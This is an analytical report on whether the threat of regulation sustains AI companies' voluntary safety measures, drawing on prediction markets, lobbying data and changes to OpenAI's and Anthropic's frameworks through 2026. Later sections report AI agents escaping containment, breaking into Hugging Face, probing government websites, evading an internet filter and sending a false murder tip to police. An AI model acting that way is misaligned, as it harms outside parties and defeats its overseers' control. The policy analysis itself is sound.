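Few people made these forecasts, and Manifold's users bet play money. On Polymarket, where traders use real money, a market on the same bill attracted 519 traders and $554,000 in bets, according to Struct, a site that displays trading data. A developer with an interest in the odds could have moved a market of that size cheaply. In KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor’s Race?*, experts said that such markets can be informative but are vulnerable to inefficiency and manipulation. Most of the money in prediction markets is bet on other subjects, with sport accounting for 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a regular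 column on forecasting.

Forecasters may also underestimate laws that get little publicity. In June 2025 Manifold showed a 24% chance that New York would have an AI safety bill that year, and the governor signed the RAISE Act that December. One case proves little, because events with a 24% chance should happen about a quarter of the time. But a developer's lobbyists in Albany may well have put the chance higher, and their estimate, not Manifold's, could have influenced the developer.

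### Share prices

If a law would cost a company money, its share price should fall when the law becomes more likely. An event study tests this in three steps:

1. Using data from an ordinary period, the researcher estimates how the company's shares usually move with the market.
2. For the day of the news, the researcher calculates the abnormal return, R − (α + β × M), where R is the return on the company's shares, M is the return on the whole market, and α and β come from the first step.
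3. Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's market value gives the gain or loss in dollars.

Dividing that loss by the rise in the law's probability would give an estimate of what investors think the law would cost, the figure missing from the SB 1047 example.

The method works badly for an AI safety bill and a very large company. Removing a 23% chance of a $100 million cost is worth $23 million, or about a thousandth of 1% of the value of a $2 trillion company. Ordinary news can change such a company's value by 1%, or $20 billion, in a day. The veto of SB 1047 could have raised its value by that much only if investors had expected the law to cost it about $87 billion.

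The effect might have been large enough to see for OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither had listed shares at the time. Traders could later bet on Anthropic's value indirectly. Another edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that when the federal government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" early in 2026, the value implied by one such bet fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two. It also reports that the Polymarket odds of Anthropic being worth at least $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76%, then rebounded to 83%.

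The quick recovery suggests that traders soon stopped taking the threat seriously, or that they thought publicity from the dispute would help Anthropic as much as the label hurt it. Because the label was a punishment rather than a safety rule, the reaction to it is weak evidence of how investors would value a law on testing. Daily prices do have an advantage over quarterly lobbying figures, which would miss a short-lived threat. In June, for example, cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected Anthropic's latest standoff with the administration to end within 48 hours and another to follow six weeks later.

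Share prices also reflect what investors believe, and executives often know more than investors do. Once Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, researchers will at least be able to compare how investors react to a bill with how the company responds.

### Private documents

A budget request for a testing team, made because a bill was about to pass, would be better evidence than any of these measures. Such documents usually become public only when a court or legislature obtains them, and several opportunities may be coming. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy policies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also produce internal records. Senator Ed Markey told Politico that technology executives would receive a large number of subpoenas.

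Documents from lawsuits may understate how much a company worried about regulation. Lawyers are most likely to write about a pending bill, and legal privilege lets a company withhold much of their advice. The documents that are released may therefore discuss danger, cost and publicity at length but hardly mention the law, even if the company thought about it constantly. Opposing lawyers also choose which documents to put before a court, and they look for evidence that the company ignored a risk, not for its reasons for adopting a safeguard.

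Journalists can sometimes learn about expectations sooner. Gold (2026) reported on 2 October, in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, that industry leaders were "bracing for a Democrat-controlled Congress" despite a warm welcome at the White House. This is good evidence of a perceived threat because it was published before the election confirmed their expectation. But it describes industry leaders in general, and any one of them may have been less worried than the rest.

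### When scrutiny discourages promises

The models of threatened laws assume that a stronger threat leads companies to do more voluntarily, but lawyers have given AI companies a reason to promise less. Two weeks after the November 2026 elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised them to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) told companies to check that any commitment was consistent with what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and with their duties under state and local law.

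The cost of a public promise includes the penalty for breaking it multiplied by the chance that the company is caught. With a hypothetical penalty of $50 million, a 2% chance adds $1 million to that cost, and a 20% chance adds $10 million. More hearings and subpoenas raise the chance even if no new law passes. Anthropic describes a related danger in a prospectus passage that Lansing quotes. It says regulators have used its disclosures "as the basis for heightened scrutiny" or stricter requirements, compared with less transparent competitors.

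WilmerHale also advised companies to prepare early, by working out the cost of complying with bills as they advance "rather than waiting for enactment" and by building compliance programmes around elements that many proposals share, such as risk assessments and incident reporting. A company that followed all of this advice would do more in private while making fewer public promises. Researchers who count published commitments would see a decline and might conclude that the threat of regulation had no effect, or that the company had stopped caring about safety.

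The advice shows what one law firm thought prudent, but not whether its clients followed it. WilmerHale also earns money from companies that worry about investigations, so it has little reason to play down the risk. Still, the advice makes it harder to draw conclusions from promises alone. A company takes on more legal risk than the 2023 signatories did if it makes a specific public promise when Congress is about to investigate it, and accepting that risk is modest evidence that it means to keep the promise.

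### Threats that safeguards have already reduced

Even an accurate measure of the perceived threat will mislead if a researcher takes it too late, because early safeguards can make a law less likely, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model.

This may have happened with SB 1047. If the federal testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 29 August 2024 helped persuade Newsom to veto the bill, they may have contributed to the fall in the odds during September. In that case, a researcher who matched the agreements with the 23% odds of 20 September would underestimate the threat the companies faced when they acted, because the agreements had helped to reduce it.

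Political spending causes the same difficulty. Sacha Haworth, director of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, told Wired that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding AI regulation altogether. Wherever that worked, no bill appeared, and a law would look unlikely because the industry had been worried enough to spend heavily.

Forecasting sites could ask how likely a law is if companies do nothing. Manifold already hosts conditional questions, including one on whether AI would cause $500 million in damage if SB 1047 became law. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a state will require outside audits by a certain date, first if no leading developer has started them voluntarily and then if most have. The gap between the two estimates would partly reflect other causes, such as an accident that leads developers to start audits and legislators to require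 them. But the first estimate would be closer to the threat that developers face than a forecast with no condition attached would be.

### A dated index

No single measure is good enough, but several together could form an index for each company, updated every month or quarter. Its core would be the expected cost of all pending laws:

T = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + …

Each p is the chance that a particular law passes if the company does nothing, and each C is what it would cost the company. The other measures would show whether the company was paying attention.

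| Component | What it would show | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of each law without new safeguards | How likely the law looked to outsiders | Conditional forecasts, and forecasts from before a bill becomes well known |
| Cost of each law | How much the company stood to lose | The company's own estimates |
| Lobbying as a share of revenue | Whether the company was devoting more effort to politics | Spending by topic, and comparable figures for the states |
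| Mentions of AI law in filings and investor calls | Whether executives thought investors should worry | Earlier filings from Anthropic, and any public prospectus from OpenAI |
| Private documents and interviews | Whether the law influenced a particular decision | Legal advice, and conversations that nobody wrote down |

A researcher could put lobbying and word counts on the same scale by measuring each in standard deviations from the company's own average. A value of 2 would then be unusually high for that company, whatever the company's size.

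Unlikely laws with enormous costs would make the index unreliable. Crowell & Moring describe a bill from September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bill has a 1% chance of passing and would cost a developer $50 billion. It would add $500 million to the index, while a disclosure law with an 80% chance and a cost of $20 million would add $16 million. If the bill's chance were 3% instead of 1%, the index would rise by $1 billion, yet forecasters can hardly tell those probabilities apart. Researchers should therefore calculate the index both with and without such bills.

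The index's components should also appear separately, because they can move in opposite directions. In September 2026 OpenAI was finishing a record quarter of lobbying while its president withdrew $25 million from election spending, and an average would hide both facts. Whoever builds the index should fix the weights before looking at the safeguards, since they could otherwise easily find weights that favour one interpretation. Each index value should date from before the company decided on the safeguard in question.

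The available evidence is much better for 2026 than for earlier years. By the autumn of 2026, journalists, lawyers and one developer's prospectus described companies that took the threat of regulation seriously. For the summer of 2023, when seven companies signed the White House commitments, the clearest figure is the $210,000 that Anthropic spent on lobbying that year. Such low spending may mean that Anthropic saw little to fear from Washington, or only that a young company had not yet hired many lobbyists.

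## What companies did when the federal threat receded

From January 2025 until the spring of 2026, the US government stopped planning safety rules for AI developers and tried to keep the states from making their own. This period is an unusually good test of whether the threat of regulation sustains safeguards, because AI played almost no part in the November 2024 election that brought about the change. The public was probably about as worried about AI in February 2025 as it had been in October 2024. If companies had been maintaining their safeguards out of fear of federal regulation, they would probably have weakened some of them.

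### The retreat in dates

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, the Trump administration issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Trump's advisers had to look for any action under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The government also stopped requiring developers to give it their safety test results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

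Companies had reason to expect the repeal of Biden's order, since the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised it. The perceived threat of regulation therefore probably fell when Trump won in November, if not before.

The federal threat had also been weaker to begin with than the headlines suggested. Biden's order required companies to do little beyond provide information, and no strict federal bill had been close to passing. The order might soon have mattered more, because by outside estimates, models large enough to trigger its reporting duties began to appear only in early 2025.

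The states could still legislate. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A developer in California may therefore have faced a greater threat of regulation that summer than a year earlier, even though the federal government had lost interest.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March the White House released a four-page framework for legislation. Gallagher notes that it called for overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. By May none of this had displaced a state law, and the Commerce Department's review was stalled, according to the National Law Review. The federal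 retreat was ending by then, as the administration was reportedly considering whether to make developers get clearance before releasing their most advanced models.

### What weakened

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, less than three months after Trump revoked Biden's order. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

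OpenAI's stated reason was that a competitor's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". If one company's model will help anybody make a weapon, a second company prevents less harm by refusing to help. OpenAI said it was updating the framework because of more capable models, more frequent releases, a growing number of competitors and its own experience, and it did not mention politics.

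The clause could make OpenAI's safeguards depend on those of the least careful frontier company. If OpenAI required safeguards worth 80 points and a competitor released an equally dangerous model with safeguards worth 30, OpenAI could lower its own to 31, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. As of spring 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, even in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

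The same update removed persuasion from the capabilities that OpenAI tests under the framework. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria, which cover only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead restrict political uses of its products and investigate misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that a text tied to Europe's AI Act had also changed tests for disinformation from mandatory to voluntary.

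Companies published some safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and was late with the model card, though it had called that first release experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

In February 2026 Google released an update to its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when performance improves materially. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published any. A Google spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had found it safe to release. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects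 that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

However, OpenAI had published a system card late even while Biden's order was still in force. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the system card in August. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Faster releases could explain both the late documents and the shorter reviews without any change in the threat of regulation.

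Anthropic made the most prominent retreat. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures fell behind its models. In the October 2024 edition, Anthropic promised more explicitly that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, the company would stop training until that security was in place.

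The 24 February 2026 edition dropped this pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, but its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

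Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the safeguards for later thresholds were very hard for one company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulatory input.

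Anthropic said it had hoped that governments would by now be helping to impose similar safeguards on everybody, and that without that prospect, a pause would mostly have let competitors overtake it. This still fits the view that the threat of regulation sustained voluntary safeguards, since the pledge weakened when regulation became less likely. But on Anthropic's account, the prospect of regulation would have sustained the pledge through its effect on competitors rather than through Anthropic's own fear of a law. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming politics, because it campaigns for laws that would bind those competitors.

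Anthropic may also have had a less political reason for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced Anthropic to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. A company that found such a flaw might have rewritten its policy under any government.

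The old pledge was also less firm than it looked, because it had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how the clause changed. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That was three weeks before Trump's election, so the federal retreat can't have caused the change.

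### What held or grew

Developers kept publishing system cards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases for which the company had published safety findings, and four of them (Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5) came out after Trump revoked Biden's order. OpenAI promised to publish its findings with every frontier model, but it had just decided that GPT-4.1 did not count as a frontier model.

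The April 2025 update to OpenAI's framework also made some parts stricter. OpenAI added reports on how well its safeguards work and began to track separately whether its models could speed up AI research. If a model reached the highest level of danger, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI, which had said the least about politics, still had a promise to stop after Anthropic dropped its own. The promise was easy to make at the time, because OpenAI said that none of its models was at that level and that it expected to revise the framework before any was.

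The strongest evidence that companies deserve the credit concerns biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) without knowing whether its model was dangerous enough to need them. The protections include tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The model passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results.

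In July OpenAI likewise applied its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and run code. It did so as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

These protections were expensive. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that the security standard alone would require 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. No American law required any of these protections in the summer of 2025, and the federal government was moving away from such requirements. Anthropic kept the protections when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Williams and Freund, who at first criticized the rewrite, stress that it lowered none of the company's existing safeguards.

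The threat of regulation can still explain part of this. Anthropic had committed to ASL-3 in 2023 and developed much of it while Biden was president. Abandoning it in May 2025 would have broken a published promise, which could have drawn the Federal Trade Commission's attention. Europe's duties for the most powerful models were also due to take effect three months later. But those duties let companies decide how strictly to screen for biological misuse, and Anthropic could have chosen cheaper screening.

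OpenAI and Anthropic also kept letting the government test their models, the practice closest to what the federal government had stopped requiring. In September 2025, both described recent work with the federal testing institute, which the Trump administration had renamed but not closed. Their agreements with the institute dated from 2024, and both companies wanted good relations with an administration that buys AI and controls exports, so government influence other than the threat of a safety law could also have kept the tests going.

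Other companies did more than before. Six of them published their first safety frameworks just before the Seoul deadline in February 2025. Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. They cover models that Anthropic uses internally if those pose significant extra risks, and they must explain why the company thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals and grades the company's own progress on them. These measures are weaker than a promise to pause, because Anthropic can report that the risk is high and carry on. It must get an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the published report leaves out important information.

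### Were the weakened safeguards the ones that no law covered?

As the federal government withdrew, California and New York were introducing laws and the EU was introducing its code of practice. These rules could have kept some safeguards in place. If so, companies should have maintained the safeguards the rules covered better than the rest.

| Safeguard | Do state or EU rules cover it? | What happened by spring 2026 |
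|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | More companies did it |
| Publishing a report with each major model | Yes | Mostly continued, with gaps |
| Assessing risks from models used internally | Yes | Anthropic did more |
| Testing for manipulation | Yes, in the EU code | OpenAI removed it from one framework and put it in another |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Loosely, because companies set their own standard | Anthropic and OpenAI did more |
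| Pausing if safeguards are not ready | Loosely, for the same reason | Anthropic dropped its pledge and OpenAI kept a narrower one |
| Keeping safeguards regardless of competitors | No | Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their promises |
| Protecting models from hostile states | No specific standard at this level | Anthropic turned its commitment into advice for the whole industry |

The safeguards that the law didn't cover weakened more than those it did. Even Anthropic's additions stayed close to the law. Williams and Freund find that its Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the reports that California and the EU code require. But if Gallagher is right about the model behind Google's Deep Think update, Google neglected a safeguard that the law covered, because the update came six weeks after California began requiring a report with each new frontier model.

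The manipulation row is especially useful because it follows one company and one risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, when Europe seemed likely to make such tests optional. The final EU code, published in July, made harmful manipulation one of the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI later published a separate document for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In its announcement, OpenAI listed the California law and the EU code among the requirements behind the document, and harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. This is fairly good evidence that a binding rule restored something OpenAI had decided to leave out. However, OpenAI had continued to study persuasion, so the rule may have changed its written policy more than its practice.

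The table has a serious weakness because the safeguards in its upper rows are mostly cheap. Legislators tend to copy what companies already do without much difficulty, and publishing a framework costs far less than pausing development. Competition would therefore have weakened the safeguards the law didn't cover more than those it did, even if no company cared about the law. But the biological protections grew even though they were expensive and the law covered them only loosely, which counts against the idea that companies keep only what a law specifically requires.

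Comparing the two groups also can't isolate the effect of the federal retreat. Let F be the effect of the retreat on a typical safeguard, S the effect of the state and European rules, and O the effect of everything else, such as competition. Then

change in covered safeguards = F + S + O

change in uncovered safeguards = F + O

Even if F and O were the same for both groups, subtracting the second line from the first would leave only S, so the comparison would measure how much the new laws helped but not how much the retreat hurt. The uncovered safeguards, taken alone, reflect both F and O, and the record provides no clean way to separate the two.

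Competition is the hardest part of O to remove. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. If OpenAI wrote its clause about competitors in response to an event that day, R1's release is at least as likely a cause as the revocation, because the clause is about other companies' models.

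Growing capabilities, another part of O, gave Anthropic a reason to activate its biological protections but also raised the cost of keeping its pledge to pause. In Glachant's model, a company keeps a promise only while the cost stays below a limit that depends on the threat of a law. Suppose that the limit was 60 before the federal retreat and 30 after it, and that the pledge cost 10 in 2023, when no model was near the thresholds. Anthropic would have kept the pledge then under either limit. If the cost had risen to 50 by 2026, the retreat would explain why Anthropic dropped the pledge, but if it had risen to 80, Anthropic would have dropped it even without the retreat.

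Anthropic's account suggests a figure closer to 80. It cites the research organisation RAND, which says that nobody can yet achieve the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Carrying out a pledge to wait for that level of security could have meant stopping for years. A serious threat of federal regulation might have persuaded Anthropic to leave the pledge in place a while longer, but probably not to carry it out.

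### What a count would miss

A simple count of the changes would favour the company reading, since companies kept or extended more safeguards than they weakened. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But that figure includes OpenAI's April update, which added new reports but also dropped persuasion and allowed OpenAI to reduce its own safeguards in response to a careless competitor. Anthropic says it issued three more editions of its policy between April and May 2026, but the number of editions doesn't show whether the policy became stricter.

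The kept and weakened safeguards should not carry equal weight either. On the invented figures used earlier, each kept safeguard multiplied the odds in favour of the company reading by 1.6, and each abandoned one multiplied the odds in favour of the threat reading by 2.5. Four kept and two abandoned safeguards would barely change the odds, multiplying those for the company reading by 1.6⁴ / 2.5², or about 1.05. This calculation also treats each safeguard as a separate piece of evidence, although OpenAI's changes all came from one rewrite and Anthropic's from another.

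The safeguards that survived also deserve less weight as evidence because the federal threat was modest to begin with and other threats were growing. Companies that feared regulation by California and the European Union had good reason to keep publishing frameworks whatever the federal government did. The biological protections are the main exception, and they make it likely that Anthropic and OpenAI would have had substantial safeguards in 2025 without a federal threat. The evidence that the federal retreat did harm is weaker, consisting mostly of Anthropic's reference to the political climate, which it listed alongside reasons that would have mattered under any president.

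Some of the harm may also not have happened yet. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead. Nearly all the commitments that it and OpenAI gave up concerned models they had not yet built. A count that stops in the spring of 2026 therefore shows weaker promises but very little change in conduct. It would look the same whether the abandoned promises were empty or would have stopped a dangerous model a year later.

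## What companies did when the threat returned in 2026

The threat of federal regulation began to return in the spring of 2026, largely because of Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic said the model could exploit software weaknesses at an unprecedented pace, and gave only a small group of organisations access to it. Until that spring, the Trump administration had taken a more hands-off approach, as CNN's Hadas Gold explains in *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday* (2026).

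If the threat of regulation produces safeguards, its return in 2026 should have produced new ones. But the evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret than the evidence from 2025. Anthropic held back its Mythos model before officials began talking about vetting, so that talk can't have caused the safeguard. The model's abilities probably caused both Anthropic's caution and the government's interest.

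### Vetting, and two models offline

By early May, White House staff had briefed leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order under which the government would review models before release. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, adds that a White House official called talk of an order "speculation".

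By 20 May the review in the draft was voluntary. Gold's sources said one version gave the government 90 days with a model before launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump declined to sign on 21 May because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Geo News' *Trump's AI oversight executive order explained* (2026). On 2 June he signed an order that asks companies for up to 30 days with a model, as Cameron reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

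Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped a release without any new law, using export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department that users could get around the models' safety rules. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

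A promise a company makes to get its products back on sale is hardly voluntary. OpenAI's conduct that month is more informative because nobody ordered it to act. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a few vetted partners. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". He probably would not have chosen this restriction himself, and a request is harder to refuse when it comes from a government that is willing to take a competitor's models offline. This is one of the clearest AI cases for crediting the government. But the government's leverage came from an existing export law, so this is an example of the shadow of hierarchy rather than of companies anticipating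 a safety law.

The White House finalised its voluntary vetting plan in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether companies were following it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described one of the plan's exemptions in August, after a White House meeting with technology companies.

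### Break-ins and pauses

In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed further incidents by the end of September. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

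Both companies paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a wider pause, covering other training and use of its most capable models with software tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got past an internet filter on 20 September.

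The September pause fits poorly with the view that companies act because they fear a new federal law. On 14 September Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A day later House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Senate's second-ranking Republican saw no bill close to a vote, and the House was about to recess until after the election.

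But Trump could still threaten companies with existing rules while opposing new ones. In the same post, he claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, and after June they had reason to believe him. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which it disclosed on 30 September. According to the blog AI Central, the investigation had already been under way for weeks and concerned how companies contain their agents and disclose incidents. It cannot have influenced the August pauses if the companies did not know about it then.

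The break-ins explain the pauses better than the threat of a new law does. Neither company appears to have stopped training because of the talk of vetting in May, and both had suffered break-ins by the time they stopped. The pauses also covered the kind of work in which agents had escaped. A company preparing for the bills then before Congress would more likely have hired auditors or set up incident reporting.

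The break-ins also strengthened the case for a law. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who wanted a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme, wrote to congressional leaders that the recent hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes the letter and describes several new efforts to regulate AI in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave public warnings. The letter is unusually direct evidence that the push for a law and the companies' pause had a common cause, because the senators cited the same hacking that had led the companies to pause.

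Even so, we can't fully separate the incidents from the law. Breaking into another organisation's computers can be illegal whether a person or a model does it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI soon faced a class action that relied on a California law against computer misuse. A company that stops training after such an incident may be trying to prevent harm, limit its legal liability, or both.

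Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's internal concern was enough to produce this safeguard. It doesn't show that a stronger threat of regulation would have produced it, since the break-in itself finally changed the company's conduct.

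### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 308 words. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Sam Altman as OpenAI's signatory, but the copy Trump posted names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026).

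The accord has four layers of control, which the table compares with what the signatories were already doing.

| Layer | What each company should do | What signatories already did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems | All the leading developers tested their models, but agents had still escaped |
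| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Most developers had safety teams, but the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent evaluator assess the controls | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised this, but OpenAI was still finalising contracts in October |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | Practice varied, and Meta was still refining how its board worked in October |

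The accord probably required little that the leading companies had not already promised. AI Central points out that the accord required less than these companies had publicly demanded that month. AI Central's claim that every signatory already had all four layers is too generous, as the third column shows.

The companies wanted outside auditors before the administration did. Eastland writes that the industry had clamoured for independent evaluators, while officials distrusted the groups best suited to the work, partly because of their ties to the effective altruism movement. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The companies seem to have persuaded the White House, so the White House can't take much credit for the idea. State legislators and members of Congress have a better claim to credit, since Illinois had already passed a law requiring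 audits and several federal bills would require them.

No company faces a penalty for breaking the accord. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that no federal agency will supervise compliance and that there is no government certification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set a common method of testing. Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the 2023 commitments contained specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the new accord lacks. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

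The signatories also put a version of the company reading into the text. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their statement that they are committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". This is weak evidence, because a company that feared a law would also have good reason to sign that statement. As in 2023, the companies accepted a text that treated legislation as a possible next step. It says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

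In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a regulator gives up a law in return for an agreement. Trump already opposed a law, so he had none to give up. The accord therefore looks more like Lyon and Maxwell's fallback, a voluntary programme that a government offers when it isn't going to legislate. Trump had a political motive for wanting an accord. The congressional elections were five weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI, according to a Quinnipiac poll that Eastland cites. The companies may also have been thinking of the next Congress, which could be much less friendly to them than Trump.

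The signatories soon disagreed with the White House about what they had agreed to. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that telling the government about such incidents and fixing them was "not optional", according to the Los Angeles Times. The accord did not make disclosure compulsory, but a company could reasonably take that response as a warning.

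### Why companies asked for binding laws

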